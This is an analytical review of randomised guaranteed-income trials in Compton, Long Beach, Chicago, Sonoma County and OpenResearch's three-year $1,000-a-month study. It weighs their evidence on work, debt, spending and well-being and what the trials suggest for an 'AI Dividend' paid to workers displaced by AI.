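In Compton the payment schedule made little difference. Of the 14 outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, only food security differed between the two schedules, and only at a looser 10% significance threshold. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 14 comparisons. The fall in employment was, if anything, larger among those paid quarterly. The researchers had not expected timing to matter so little, according to Stanford University's *Guaranteed income can lower household spending while reducing debt* (2025).

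They found larger differences in outcomes they had not singled out beforehand. People paid twice a month owed $1,074 less on credit cards than controls, who owed $4,449 on average, while people paid quarterly owed slightly more than controls. Twice-monthly payments may make it easier to cover a monthly card bill or to avoid putting groceries on the card.

The twice-monthly group also owned vehicles worth about $4,300 more than the controls', though this difference could easily be due to chance, and had roughly $1,200 less in bank and retirement accounts. The category of debt that includes car loans was, if anything, smaller in this group. It should have been larger if some families had used their savings for a down payment and the regular cash for the instalments.

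Balakrishnan and colleagues also cite research on unemployment benefits early in the pandemic, which is closer to the situation of someone who has just lost a job. People whose weekly benefits arrived on time were more likely to keep up their debt payments than people who received about five weeks' benefits in a late lump sum. The AI Dividend's monthly payments should suit rent and card bills reasonably well if they arrive on time.

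### Women, men and single mothers

Women made up 78% of those surveyed, and they did better than men on several measures. Excluding the payment, household income was $231 lower than the controls' for female recipients and $675 lower for male recipients, though that difference between the sexes could be due to chance. Women also reported feeling more financially secure than female controls did, while men felt less secure than male controls.

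It is hard to see why giving men money would make them feel less secure. Nor is it clear what explains their households' missing $675, since male recipients worked about as much as male controls. The survey included only 239 men, so a few unusual households could have produced these results.

The most hopeful figures are for the 240 single mothers. They were as likely to have a job as single mothers in the control group and worked 6.4 hours a week more. Their income, including the payment, was $831 a month higher. The payment might have covered childcare or transport that let them accept more shifts, but the researchers did not test this.

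These results also need caution, because the researchers decided to look at single mothers only after seeing the results for women. The increase in hours was significant only at the 10% level, and the $831 gain includes the payment itself. Without the payment, the gain was $317, with a range from a loss of about $130 to a gain of about $760. Single mothers who got the cash also had worse food security than those who did not, which would be surprising if they had $831 more to spend. The difference between single mothers and other households is stronger evidence. Without the payment, other recipients' income was $503 lower than the controls', and chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the two groups. This difference would be worth testing in another trial.

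### The two versions of the paper

The researchers first published their results in November 2024 as *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*. The May 2025 version has the same main estimates but a new title and a different emphasis. The first abstract gives the 13-point fall in participation. The second opens with payment frequency, reports no change in overall labour supply and says only that the transfers "affected part-time work", without giving the direction or size of the effect.

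The newer paper is more careful in other ways. It specifies that the $302 fall in spending excludes major durable goods, points out the puzzle about quarterly recipients, and lists the lack of earlier spending data among its weaknesses. It also notes that low response rates made the estimates for assets and debt imprecise, and that the trial can't show what happened when the payments ended.

In the 2024 version, Balakrishnan and colleagues reported that women, Black people, younger people and those with higher incomes were more likely to complete the survey. The later version omits this finding. The pattern held in both groups, so it needn't bias the comparison, but the results may describe those people better than the rest of the sample.

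### What supporters and critics made of it

The researchers interpret the results as a slower recovery from the pandemic among recipients, who may have put the extra money toward debt or time with family instead of returning to their old level of spending. This interpretation is reasonable but depends heavily on the debt result. The headline of Stanford University's article presents debt reduction as a finding, but according to the text below it, the fall was not statistically significant.

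F4GI has used the trial to argue for a more generous federal Child Tax Credit. The Jain Family Institute's *New Publication from the Compton Pledge* describes a policy brief in which two F4GI staff members and Landry dispute the claim that such a credit would discourage single mothers from working. They argue that single mothers in Compton worked more and earned an extra $317 a month, but the true effect on earnings could plausibly have been negative. Landry mostly leaves subgroup results out of his own review because choosing the groups for whom cash looks most effective in a single study is likely to pick out chance findings, a concern that also applies to this brief. University of Chicago Urban Labs, which reviewed Compton and two other trials for local policymakers, observed that advocates often highlight the more positive findings.

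Critics have been selective too. Fleming (2025), in *Compton*, a commentary for the free-market Pacific Research Institute, concluded that the programme encouraged people to work less and barely reduced their debts. The first claim has some support, at least for people who worked little or not at all at the start. He also wrote that recipients were evicted less, but the survey measured only how likely they thought they were to be evicted.

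He added that recipients smoked more and either lied about it or bought cheaper cigarettes. The evidence for more smoking comes from a technique for asking about sensitive behaviour. The researchers gave some people a list of three ordinary activities and others the same list plus smoking, and asked only how many applied to them. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who smoke. By this method, the cash raised smoking by 15 percentage points. But the same method put physical violence by a partner at 10% in the control group and found that the cash reduced it by 20 points, which implies an impossible rate of minus 10% among recipients. The estimates are so noisy that neither result deserves much weight.

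Fleming's argument is stronger when he asks who would pay for a permanent programme, since private donors funded this one, and when he points out that families could fall back into debt.

### If a household has lost a wage

Families qualified for the Compton Pledge because their income was low, and more than half of those surveyed worked at least 20 hours a week when the programme began. The average household had more than four people, so $450 a month came to about $100 per person, usually on top of somebody's earnings. By contrast, a laid-off programmer who lives alone might have no income other than the AI Dividend's $1,000.

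The difference changes what the money can do. Suppose a household with the control group's average income of $3,341 a month loses a wage of $1,976, the amount the average control participant earned. A payment of $450 would replace less than a quarter of that wage, and $1,000 would replace about half. Either way the family would still be short, and would probably spend the money on rent and groceries. It might end the year with more debt than it started with, even if the cash had kept it from borrowing much more. An evaluation that measured only whether recipients' debts had fallen would miss that benefit.

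The Compton participants most comparable to AI Dividend recipients are those who had no job in January 2021, and their result suggests that cash can delay a return to work. The AI Dividend pays more per person, which might make the effect larger. But many people in Compton could return to jobs in shops, restaurants and warehouses as the pandemic eased. A copywriter whose clients now use a chatbot may have no similar job to return to, in which case the cash would reduce employment less.

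Some of the fall in employment in Compton could also have been temporary. The researchers asked about work while the payments were still arriving, so they can't tell how many recipients without work found jobs after the payments ended, or whether those jobs were any better.

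## The Long Beach, Chicago and Sonoma County pilots

In Long Beach, a port city just south of Compton, researchers surveyed families during the payments, as in Compton, and again two months after the last one. F4GI helped run that pilot and supported others in Chicago and Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. All three paid $500 a month. Only Long Beach appears to have published results from a randomised trial, and that trial was small.

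### How the Long Beach Pledge worked

The Long Beach Pledge gave 12 months of payments to families with children and incomes below the federal poverty line. Phase 1 began in May 2023 with 250 single-earner households in one ZIP code, and Phase 2 began in March 2024 with 200 households in five other ZIP codes. The city led the programme, while F4GI recruited applicants, checked their eligibility, ran the lottery and sent the payments. A team from California State University, Long Beach did the research.

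About 2,800 people applied for the first 250 places, according to the City of Long Beach's *Long Beach Pledge Guaranteed Income Pilot Program to Expand with Second Cohort* (2023). The second phase had $1.2 million from the city's homelessness emergency fund, exactly enough to pay 200 families $500 a month for a year.

The researchers studied only the single parents, more than nine in ten of whom were women.

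| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single parents offered the payment | 184 | 170 |
| Single parents in the control group | 79 | 249 |
| Answered the survey before payments began | 56% | 41% |
| Answered midway through the programme | 63% | 46% |
| Answered two months after it ended | 51% | 46% |

Phase 1's control group was small because only 263 single parents were eligible and most of them won the lottery. About half did not answer the final survey. The published percentages are consistent with responses from 94 recipients and 40 controls, so one control changing an answer would move the control group's figure by 2.5 percentage points.

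### Did recipients work less?

In *Long Beach Pledge*, Mileva, Woodward and Zentgraf (2024) found no significant difference between Phase 1 recipients and controls in employment or hours worked, during or after the programme. They concluded that the money "did not discourage recipients" from paid work.

The trial was too small to make that clear. Midway through, 122 recipients and 44 controls answered the survey. If about half of each group was working, the margin of error on the difference was roughly 17 percentage points. The researchers could easily have missed a fall as large as the 13 points found in Compton among people who had little or no work at the start. They also gave no employment rates for the two groups, so readers can't tell which group was more likely to be working.

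The researchers did report two encouraging results. Midway through, 9% of recipients were "very satisfied" with their employment situation, compared with none of the controls, but this advantage had disappeared by the final survey. In that survey, 3.2% of recipients reported a significant increase in their pay over the past year, and again no controls did. The researchers call this statistically significant, but 3.2% of 94 people is three people. Even if the cash had no effect on pay, the lottery would have put all three among the recipients about a third of the time.

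The interviews are more useful for showing how cash might help someone get a job. A mother of three, whom the researchers call Natalia, spent some of the money on a nursing assistant's licence fee, a real estate licence test and medical scrubs, and had found a better job by the middle of the programme. About a quarter of the 38 parents whose interviews were analysed had started new jobs since applying to the programme. Mileva, Steimetz and colleagues (2023), in *Long Beach Guaranteed Income Pilot Project Mid-Program Evaluation Report Phase 1*, treat this as evidence that the cash may encourage employment. But they didn't interview a control group, so they couldn't know whether a quarter was unusual.

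Sixteen of the 38 had no job. Five of them said they would need childcare before they could work, and three received disability benefits. $500 a month may not change much for people in their position, since full-time childcare can easily cost more than that.

The Phase 2 survey also asked about employment, but *Long Beach Pledge* (Mileva, Woodward and Zentgraf, 2025), the final report on that phase, gives no results for it. This is a pity, because Phase 2 had many more controls. The report mentions a mother of four who was working more and spending less time with her children now that the payments had stopped, which is consistent with an income effect. At least nine of the 19 parents interviewed at the end were in education or training, and one said she couldn't have put so much effort into her studies without the money. The cash may well have reduced work for some parents while helping others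 prepare for better jobs.

### Food, housing and stress

Phase 1 recipients did better than controls on many measures of hardship, while Phase 2 produced few significant results. The table shows the differences between recipients and controls in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences the researchers found statistically significant, and a dash means their final report gives no figure.

| Share of parents who reported | Phase 1, during | Phase 1, after | Phase 2, during | Phase 2, after |
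|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fall in their debt | +18* | +7 | +20* | +6 |
| Worry about becoming homeless | −17* | −7 | – | −6 |
| Feeling depressed or hopeless most of the time | – | −9 | – | −17* |
| Frequent stress | −18* | −5 | – | −15* |

The Phase 1 stress figures cover parents who felt significantly stressed "often" or "almost always", while the Phase 2 figures cover only those who answered "almost always". The earlier Phase 1 report gives the share midway through the programme as 37% of recipients and 55% of controls, but the final report gives 37% and 43% for what seems to be the same survey. The final report's figures match 35 of 94 recipients and 17 of 40 controls, so they probably come from the final survey and ended up in the wrong paragraph, and the table treats them as final-survey results.

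Food security improved in Phase 1. Midway through, significantly fewer recipients than controls often did not have enough food for everyone at home (7% compared with 18%). Two months after the payments ended, 45% of recipients said they had cut the size of their meals in the past six months, compared with 67% of controls. In Phase 2, recipients were again likely to spend the money on food, but the researchers found no significant difference in food security in either survey.

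The housing results are harder to interpret. Phase 1 recipients worried less about rent, but they weren't significantly less likely to have missed it or to have faced eviction. Midway through Phase 1, they were 11 percentage points less likely than controls to have moved into their home within the past six months, and the researchers took this as a sign of more secure housing. In Phase 2, recipients were 9.5 points more likely to have moved in recently, and the researchers suggested that the cash may have helped them move somewhere better. Both differences were statistically significant. Either explanation could be right for some families, and interviewees in Phase 2 did use the money for security deposits. But we can't learn much from this measure about whether the programme worked if both fewer moves and more moves count in its favour.

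Another Phase 1 result looks like a reporting error. In the final survey, 35% of controls said they had lived at their address for less than a year, compared with 13% of recipients. But only 25% of controls said they had moved since March 2023, about 16 months earlier. Anyone at an address for less than a year must have moved in that time, so some controls seem to have answered one of the questions wrongly. The groups differed by only about six points on the question about moving.

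Mileva and colleagues argue that Phase 2 found so much less because families spent the money on whatever they needed most, so one family's gain in food and another's gain in housing both disappeared in the averages. This probably made effects harder to detect, but it doesn't explain the difference between the phases, because families in Phase 1 also spent the money on different things. *Long Beach Guaranteed Income Pilot Project Mid-Program Evaluation Report Phase 2* (Mileva, Steimetz and colleagues, 2025) had described the spending patterns in the two phases as "strikingly similar".

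Chance is a simpler explanation. The researchers compared the groups on dozens of questions, so a few differences would look significant by luck. They found that Phase 1 controls were more likely to own a car, and for this reason dismissed the difference as probably accidental. Phase 1 also had only 44 controls in its mid-programme survey. Phase 2 had 108, which reduced the margin of error on a typical comparison from about 17 points to 14. The effects on food and housing in Phase 1 may therefore have been real but smaller than they looked.

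The improvement in mental health is more convincing. In Phase 2, recipients were more anxious, hopeless and irritable than controls before the payments began, but less so than controls two months after the payments ended, so it is hard to attribute the result to chance differences between the groups at the start. Their better physical health is less convincing because they already reported better health than controls at the start. Mileva and colleagues warn about both kinds of imbalance in their report. The mental health result still relies on self-reports, and recipients may have answered more favourably because the programme had given them $6,000.

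### After the last payment

Most of the benefits in Phase 1 shrank quickly once the money stopped. The debt result was no longer significant two months later, and about 45% of each group said they owed more than when the programme began. Recipients had been less likely than controls to say they were too tired to engage with their children, but by the final survey they were more likely to say so.

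In Phase 2, one mother reduced an electricity bill of almost $1,000 to about $70, but she told interviewers after the programme that her gas and power had since been cut off. Others were already behind on their rent. Some parents had expected such problems. Midway through Phase 1, a mother of five thought she would have to go back to selling her blood plasma, but she had not yet needed to when the researchers interviewed her again after the payments ended.

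A few people used the year to change their circumstances, by buying a car, qualifying for a job or moving away from an abusive partner. Most spent the $500 a month on recurring needs and still needed the money when the payments ended after 12 months. AI Dividend recipients who are back in work when their payments end should adjust more easily, but those still looking for a job could lose most of their income at once, which would be worse than what the Long Beach parents faced.

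### Chicago and Sonoma County

The Chicago Future Fund pays people who have been in prison. Equity and Transformation (EAT), a Chicago nonprofit founded by Black people who had been incarcerated, launched it in 2021, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Equity And Transformation Is Calling For Permanent Guaranteed Income*. City Bureau's *Guaranteed Income Offers Formerly Incarcerated People a Glimpse of Stability* describes how private donors funded the pilot and EAT picked recipients at random from those who qualified. The second round paid 100 people $500 a month from March 2023 to February 2024. They lived in three mostly Black neighbourhoods with a combined unemployment rate of 20%, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *EAT Chicago Releases New Report on Guaranteed Income* (2025). F4GI supported the fund, but it is unclear how.

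EAT has published surveys and interviews with participants, apparently without a control group. An evaluation quoted by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2024), a health charity, found "near unanimous" improvements in participants' finances and mental well-being and no loss of motivation to work. The second-round report also covers reoffending and month-to-month changes in income. These accounts show that people valued the money, but not whether it helped them stay out of prison or find work, since people can be motivated to work without having a job. EAT's research director leads the pilots, according to YES! Magazine's *Chicago’s Guaranteed Income Project Shows Promising Results*, so the organisation has an interest in the results.

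EAT could have followed the eligible applicants who lost the draw as a control group, although keeping in touch with people recently released from prison is difficult and costs money.

Sonoma County's Pathway to Income Equity programme paid 305 families $500 a month for two years. Families had to be expecting a baby or have a child under six, have an income of no more than 185% of the federal poverty level, and have suffered financially during the pandemic. First 5 Sonoma County, a local agency for young children, developed the programme and hired F4GI and community groups to help run it. Of the 6,450 people who applied, 2,383 passed the first screening, according to NorthBay biz's *Guaranteed Income Pilot Program Begins Monthly Payments to Sonoma County Families*. That left more than 2,000 apparently eligible families who did not get the money. The county missed the opportunity to use them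 as controls, which would have given it several times as many as Long Beach had in either phase.

First 5 planned to collect surveys and hold interviews and focus groups, but its announced plans did not include a control group. It does not appear to have published any results, even though the payments should have ended by early 2025. The programme cost $5.4 million, most of it from federal pandemic relief. Payments to families accounted for $3.66 million, and the remaining $1.74 million was for everything else, including the research.

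### What F4GI learned about paying people

The evidence that F4GI delivered the money reliably is stronger than the evidence on what the money achieved. Midway through Phase 1 in Long Beach, 92% of the recipients surveyed said their payments had arrived on schedule and without problems, and 89% said applying was easier than for comparable programmes. Only ten of the 184 single parents chosen in the first lottery dropped out before their first payment, as did eight of the 170 chosen in the second. In Compton, by comparison, one in ten of the chosen households never received the money.

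The Long Beach application was available in English, Spanish, Khmer and Tagalog, and library staff helped people who had no computer. The Long Beach Post reported that applicants did not need a Social Security or taxpayer number, which opened the programme to undocumented parents. F4GI offered four ways to receive the money, which should have helped people without bank accounts, as debit cards did in Compton. However, the Phase 1 evaluations do not report how many recipients lacked an account or which option they chose.

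Sonoma County made applying even easier. Its form took 90 seconds on average, and only the families who won the lottery had to prove that they qualified, which spared thousands of other applicants the paperwork. In a trial, however, checking only the winners would have made the groups less comparable, because it would have removed ineligible people from the group receiving payments but not from the control group. Long Beach checked eligibility before the draw, which was more work for applicants but kept the two groups comparable.

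Even so, some people who didn't qualify got through. In Phase 1, the researchers discarded five of their 43 interviews because the parents had no children living with them, were married or lived with their child's other parent. In Phase 2, they discarded three of 33 for similar reasons. Most of these parents may still have been poor enough to need the money. But if F4GI could not always establish whether a parent was single, establishing whether somebody lost a job because of AI will be much harder.

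Another risk is that a guaranteed income reduces a family's other benefits. F4GI told Long Beach applicants that the money was a charitable gift and should not be taxable, and it was preparing a tool to help them check the effect on their benefits. First 5 Sonoma County's flyer for applicants, *Pathway to Income Equity*, described the payments there as tax-free Covid disaster relief. These precautions may have worked. Midway through Phase 1, Long Beach recipients were about as likely as controls to be getting food stamps, cash welfare, housing vouchers and disability benefits, though the groups were too small for modest losses to show. Only one of the 38 parents interviewed received unemployment insurance, so the Long Beach pilot offers little guidance on how the payments affect the benefit that matters most to someone who has just been laid off.

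Eight of the 38 also wanted more help alongside the cash, such as a case manager who could direct them to affordable housing or financial advice. The researchers agreed that this would be useful but thought it should be optional, because parents liked the programme's lack of requirements. The AI Dividend's optional mentoring seems to follow the same principle.

The researchers had much more trouble keeping people in the surveys than F4GI had paying them. The researchers offered a $50 debit card for each survey, sent repeated reminders and had people phone or text those who hadn't replied. Recipients were still more likely than controls to answer the mid-programme surveys, by 11 percentage points in Phase 1 and seven in Phase 2. Neither gap was statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledged that disappointed controls might have been less willing to take part. Disappointment can't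 fully explain the missing responses, because 59% of the Phase 2 sample did not answer the first survey, before anyone knew who had been selected for payments. State earnings records could have filled some of the gaps, but the researchers did not use them in either final report.

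## The OpenResearch study of $1,000 a month for three years

From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, the most that the AI Dividend pays. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. OpenResearch, a nonprofit started by Sam Altman of OpenAI, led the study. Its director, Elizabeth Rhodes, told Onello in the interview *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?* that Altman originally wanted to find ways to soften job losses caused by AI. Rhodes herself came from research on the existing safety net, and the trial enrolled poor people whether or not they had lost a job, so it is only an indirect test of whether cash can soften job losses from AI.

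Recipients worked somewhat less than the control group, spent longer out of work and did not get better jobs. The trial was large and very few participants dropped out, so these estimates are much more precise than those from Compton or Long Beach.

### Finding 3,000 people and keeping them

Most participants (87%) answered a letter inviting them to apply for a programme that would pay "$50 or more" a month. Nearly all the others saw an advertisement in an app for checking food stamp balances. Applicants had to be between 21 and 40, with a 2019 household income of at most three times the federal poverty line. The average participant was 30 years old and lived in a household of three with an income of about $29,900. Roughly two-thirds were women, and a fifth had a bachelor's degree.

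All participants started on $50 a month, and most had received it for several months before a computer picked one in three by lottery to get $1,000 instead. This gave unreliable participants time to drop out before the lottery, so their leaving could not bias the comparison. Because the control group kept getting $50, the study measured the effect of an extra $950 a month.

To keep participants responding, the researchers paid them $10 for each short monthly survey and at least $50 for each long one, deposited directly into their bank accounts. They also asked each participant for the names of two people who would know how to reach them, and followed up with phone calls and postcards that looked handwritten. After 18 months, 97% of participants answered the long survey, and a year later 96% did. In the Compton and Long Beach experiments, only about half answered the main or final surveys.

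The state earnings records were less complete. Seven in eight participants agreed to share theirs, but many didn't give a full Social Security number, and the researchers could match only 1,907 of the 3,000. Match rates were very similar in both groups. Participants also recorded how they spent their time in a phone app, usually on one weekday and one weekend day a month.

### How much less did recipients work?

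The table gives the main results from a revised version of the employment paper by Vivalt and colleagues. Most figures combine the second and third years and give more weight to the third. The ranges come from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Control group average | Effect of the extra $950 a month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work, according to surveys | 74% | −2.3 points | −4.7 to +0.1 |
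| In work, according to state records | 61% | −6.6 points | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| In work, both sources combined | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Hours worked per week, participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |
| Own wages per year, both sources combined | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |
| Household income per year without the payments | $48,200 | −$4,300 | −$6,300 to −$2,300 |
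| Average spell without work | 7.8 months | +0.8 months | +0.1 to +1.4 |
| Job applications in the past three months | 5.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Hourly pay of those in work | $17.26 | −$0.13 | −$0.86 to +$0.60 |
| Monthly spending | $4,169 | +$284 | +$188 to +$380 |

Because the researchers measured hundreds of outcomes, they also applied a stricter test that adjusts for chance findings. The effects on combined employment, the participant's own hours, household income, time without work and spending pass this test, but those on wages, the couple's joint hours and the number of job applications do not.

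Employment fell more in the state records than in the surveys. The records leave out most freelance work, so they would exaggerate the fall if recipients had moved into gig jobs, but recipients did not report more gig work than controls. Some recipients may instead have overstated their work in surveys. The cash made recipients value work more and think less of people without jobs, which might have made them reluctant to admit they were out of work. Vivalt and colleagues prefer the combined figure of 4.1 points, which uses state records for people who shared them and surveys for those who refused.

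That is about twice the fall in the first version of the paper, from July 2024. OpenResearch's summary of the early results gives a fall of about two percentage points in employment and $1,500 a year in individual earnings, close to what the surveys alone still show. Much of the public argument about the study used these smaller numbers. The revised version is inconsistent in places. Its abstract gives a loss of $2,000 a year in individual income, and its introduction gives a 1.1-month increase in the length of spells without work. But the detailed results support $1,800 and 0.8 months, the figures Vivalt and colleagues gave in another revision, dated September 2025.

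Most of the fall of 1.3 hours a week came from people who had no job, rather than from workers shortening their hours. If 2.3 fewer people in every hundred work a 40-hour week, average hours fall by 0.9, which is about 70% of the total fall. When recipients gave up a job, it tended to be their main one, not a second or third.

Participants' partners also worked less. Averaged over all participants, partners' hours fell by about as much as participants' own. But only a third of participants lived with a partner when they enrolled, so the fall per partner may have been about three and a half hours a week. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with household income falling more than individual income.

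Vivalt and colleagues think the $4,300 estimate of the fall in household income is too large, because it comes from a single survey question that people answer less accurately than a list of income sources. Their adjusted estimate is a fall of $3,200, or 28 cents for every extra dollar of cash. The participant's own income accounts for 16 of those 28 cents. The unadjusted household figure is 38 cents. Both household figures are well below the 74 cents estimated in Compton, but that estimate was so imprecise that the two trials don't conflict.

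With the payments included, recipients still had a higher average household income in the third year than controls, at $57,710 compared with $51,570.

The effect on work grew over time. On the combined measure, employment was about three percentage points lower after 18 months and five lower after 30. The gap in the state records narrowed after the payments stopped and was no longer statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about lasting harm, but the remaining gap was fairly large and the later estimates are imprecise. The AI Dividend pays for a year at most, so the pattern suggests it would have a smaller effect on people who already have jobs, though most of its recipients probably don't have one.

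### People without a job

About 1,250 of the 3,000 participants had no job when they enrolled. They are the participants most like the AI Dividend's recipients, but Vivalt and colleagues do not appear to report a separate effect for them. They outnumbered the respondents to the Compton survey, and comparing the roughly 420 recipients and 830 controls among them would give a margin of error of about six percentage points, small enough to confirm or rule out a fall as large as the 13 points in Compton.

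The researchers interviewed some recipients. In its summary of attitudes to work, OpenResearch describes Kenzie, who was living with her parents, husband and four children when the study began and earned money by painting murals and customising shoes. She used some of the cash to qualify for an insurance licence, and by the end she had a formal job with room to advance. Other recipients used the money to get through periods of unemployment or to pay for certificates. These accounts show how cash can help someone back into work, but they don't show how many others stayed out of work longer, because OpenResearch chose them to explain why people who found jobs came to value work more.

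Recipients' average spell without a job was about three weeks longer than the controls'. This average covers nearly all participants, apparently including many who worked throughout, and it includes spells that began with someone quitting as well as those that began with a dismissal. It therefore doesn't show how much the cash lengthens the job hunt after a layoff, and the effect among people who had just lost a job could be quite different.

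Controls reported that their current unemployment had lasted 2.9 months on average, and recipients reported 0.6 months more, an increase of about a fifth. The true difference could plausibly be close to zero or as high as 1.2 months. This result also passes the stricter test. The cash therefore probably lengthened unemployment, but the trial can't show how much it would do so for a worker whose job AI has taken over.

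Vivalt and colleagues consider the increase small compared with the effect of longer unemployment benefits. This may be partly because those benefits, unlike the $1,000, stop when someone takes a job. Severance pay is a closer comparison because laid-off workers also keep it when they start a new job.

The effect on employment may also depend on the job market. In surveys, employment fell by about four percentage points in Texas and one in Illinois. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and chance could explain the difference. But jobs were growing faster in the Texas counties, and the researchers suggest that people may leave work more readily when they expect to find another job quickly. If so, the effect would probably be smaller for people displaced by AI, who may have few similar jobs to go to. The Compton results point the same way.

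### Were they holding out for better jobs?

Recipients were more likely than controls to look for work. In the average survey, about 60% of controls had searched for a job in the past three months, and the share was six percentage points higher among recipients. Recipients were also about four points more likely to have applied for a job. Both results are precise enough to rely on, but they are less encouraging than they seem, because people without jobs are more likely to look for them and the cash had left more people without jobs. Job searching also increased in the third year, perhaps because recipients knew that the money would soon end.

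Among people who applied for jobs, the control group sent an average of 11.5 applications in three months, and recipients sent 2.2 fewer. OpenResearch interprets this as a sign that recipients searched more selectively. A recipient who can pay the rent might well skip the worst vacancies and spend more time on the others.

If that were common, recipients should have applied for better jobs or held out for higher pay, but the researchers found neither. Recipients and controls applied for jobs that paid about the same. The lowest wage recipients would accept was, if anything, slightly lower, and they were no less willing to take any job on offer. Recipients who were looking for work were about six points more likely to insist that it be interesting or meaningful, but this result fails the stricter test. The evidence therefore fits a less intense search at least as well as a choosier one. Or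 the cash may have drawn in casual job seekers, who lower the average because they apply for only a few jobs.

The most important question for a displaced worker is whether a longer search leads to a better job. Vivalt told CBS News that the researchers had expected it to, but they found no effect on job quality. They asked employed participants about pay, benefits, training, security, hours, discrimination and bosses, among other things. Recipients earned 13 cents an hour less than controls, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 60 cents, or 3.5%. Recipients also reported slightly fewer opportunities for promotion, though that difference may well be due to chance.

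This is strong evidence that the cash did not improve jobs across the whole group. It is weaker evidence about people who change jobs, because the average includes everyone with a job, and many of them would have had the same job without the money. If one worker in ten used the cash to search longer and found a job that paid $3 an hour more, average pay would rise by only 30 cents, which the trial could easily miss. The comparison also covers only people with jobs, and because the cash affected who had a job, the lottery no longer guarantees that the workers in the two groups are alike.

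Some recipients got better jobs. One recipient, Lisa, took a pay cut to enter a new field, used the transfers to make up the difference, and two years later had a salary close to six figures. Judging by the averages, there were probably too few people like her to make a noticeable difference, or others did worse.

### Training, degrees and new businesses

Recipients in their twenties reduced their work more than older ones. In surveys, recipients under 30 were five percentage points less likely to have a job than controls of the same age. Employment did not fall among recipients aged 30 and over. It would be good news if the younger recipients had gone to college instead of working.

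Some younger recipients may have worked less because they were studying. Those under 30 were about two percentage points more likely than controls to enrol in education after high school, and spent about half an hour more a week on it. Neither result is statistically significant, and a two-point rise in enrolment is too small to explain a five-point fall in employment. Older recipients studied slightly less than controls, so enrolment across the whole sample rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. The researchers found no increase in completed degrees.

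The figures for job training are even smaller. About 3% of the control group planned to get some, and the share among recipients was roughly one percentage point higher. One recipient, Tara, joined a year-long training programme that led to a full-time job at a multinational company. The programme paid a stipend of $300 to $600 a month, which she could not have lived on without the transfers. Sophia finished a degree but was still looking for full-time work five months later. She had turned down two good offers because she had no working car and could not get to either workplace by bus.

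Most people who lose a job to AI have not signed up for a programme like Tara's, and the OpenResearch trial suggests that unrestricted cash alone will lead few of them to join one. The AI Dividend's mentoring and group projects may therefore matter more than its organisers' publicity about the $1,000 implies. The trial offered no training with the cash, so it can't show whether combining the two works.

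Recipients without a bachelor's degree worked about two hours a week less than similar people in the control group, while those with a degree worked almost the same hours as their counterparts. That would be encouraging for the AI Dividend, since laid-off software engineers often have degrees. But the trial included only about 600 graduates, all from households with low or moderate incomes, and the true effect on their work could be anywhere from a fall of about two hours a week to a rise of about two hours.

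The cash made people more interested in starting a business. About 58% of controls had an idea for one, and recipients were four percentage points more likely to have one. They were also more willing to take financial risks. But they were no more likely to have started or helped to start a business, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2.5 points. The businesses people started were small, such as printing T-shirts or buying a vending machine for an apartment block.

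### Spending, debt and health

Recipients reported spending $284 a month more than controls, nearly half of it on everyday items such as food, transport and clothes. In Compton, by contrast, recipients reported spending less. Of each extra dollar, about 30 cents went to reported spending and 28 cents replaced household income that people no longer earned. Net worth fell slightly, so none of the rest seems to have gone into savings, and about 44 cents is unaccounted for.

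Vivalt and colleagues think most of the missing money was spending that people forgot to report, which is common in surveys. When they scale up each spending category to match the national accounts, the missing amount falls to 25 cents of each dollar. They are probably right, but nobody knows exactly where a quarter to nearly half of the money went.

The companion paper on household finances found that recipients gained at most about $2,000 more in assets than the control group and took on $1,000 to $2,000 more debt. They were no more likely to pay their loans on time. The cash transfers raised spending while they lasted but did not leave recipients with a financial cushion afterwards.

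Stress, mental health and food security all improved in the first year, according to the companion paper on health, but most of the benefit had gone by the second year. Participants' satisfaction with their lives and finances followed the same pattern. These gains faded while the payments continued. People may have got used to a higher income, or the cash may have helped most during the worst of the pandemic. A survey after ten months of the AI Dividend could therefore find real improvements in well-being that would have faded even if the payments had continued.

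Physical health did not improve, and the researchers could rule out even small gains. Recipients used more medical care, and CBS News reported 26% more hospitalisations. They were about four percentage points more likely to report a disability or health problem, though this difference was no longer significant in the last survey. One explanation is that more people could afford to see a doctor and get a diagnosis.

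### Does the study show that cash discourages work?

The critics of guaranteed income are right on the narrow question of whether the money caused recipients to work less. The combined data make it unlikely that the reduction was due to chance.

Supporters reply that the effect is small. Luke Shaefer, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, considered the effects on employment modest at most, according to United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings*. He was commenting on the early figures, but "modest" still seems fair for a fall of about four points. For each dollar it paid out, the government would lose only about four cents in tax because of lower earnings. The effect on household income is larger. If each dollar of cash replaces 28 cents of other income, it takes about $1,390 to raise a family's income by $1,000.

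Another reply is that recipients used the time well. Economic Security Project emphasised that the cash gave people the flexibility to pursue training and careers with better prospects. Rhodes told Onello that families in the study spent more time together, and asked whether it matters if single parents work a few hours less to be with their children. Nathan, a father interviewed by OpenResearch, halved his 50-hour work week and spent the time fishing, gardening and playing Pokémon Go with his four-year-old son.

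The time diaries do not support this as a general account. Leisure increased more than any other activity, and time spent on childcare did not change, even in households with children. In the records of whom people were with, the only difference that looked significant before the stricter test was that recipients spent less time with their boss. Parents were also not the main reason for the loss of income. Household income fell by $6,300 a year among participants without children at home and by $3,000 among those with children at home, though the researchers had not planned this comparison either.

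Vivalt and colleagues offer a better defence, which is that free time has value. Many participants had tiring, badly paid jobs, and some chose to work less when they could afford to. Shawn had been working 72 hours a week before he decided to take a break and play video games. An economist would count that as a benefit to him, just as if he had spent the money on a holiday. This view is reasonable, but it applies less well to someone who lost a job involuntarily and already has more free time than they want. The fading gains in well-being also count against it, since recipients had more money and more leisure in the third year but were no happier than the controls.

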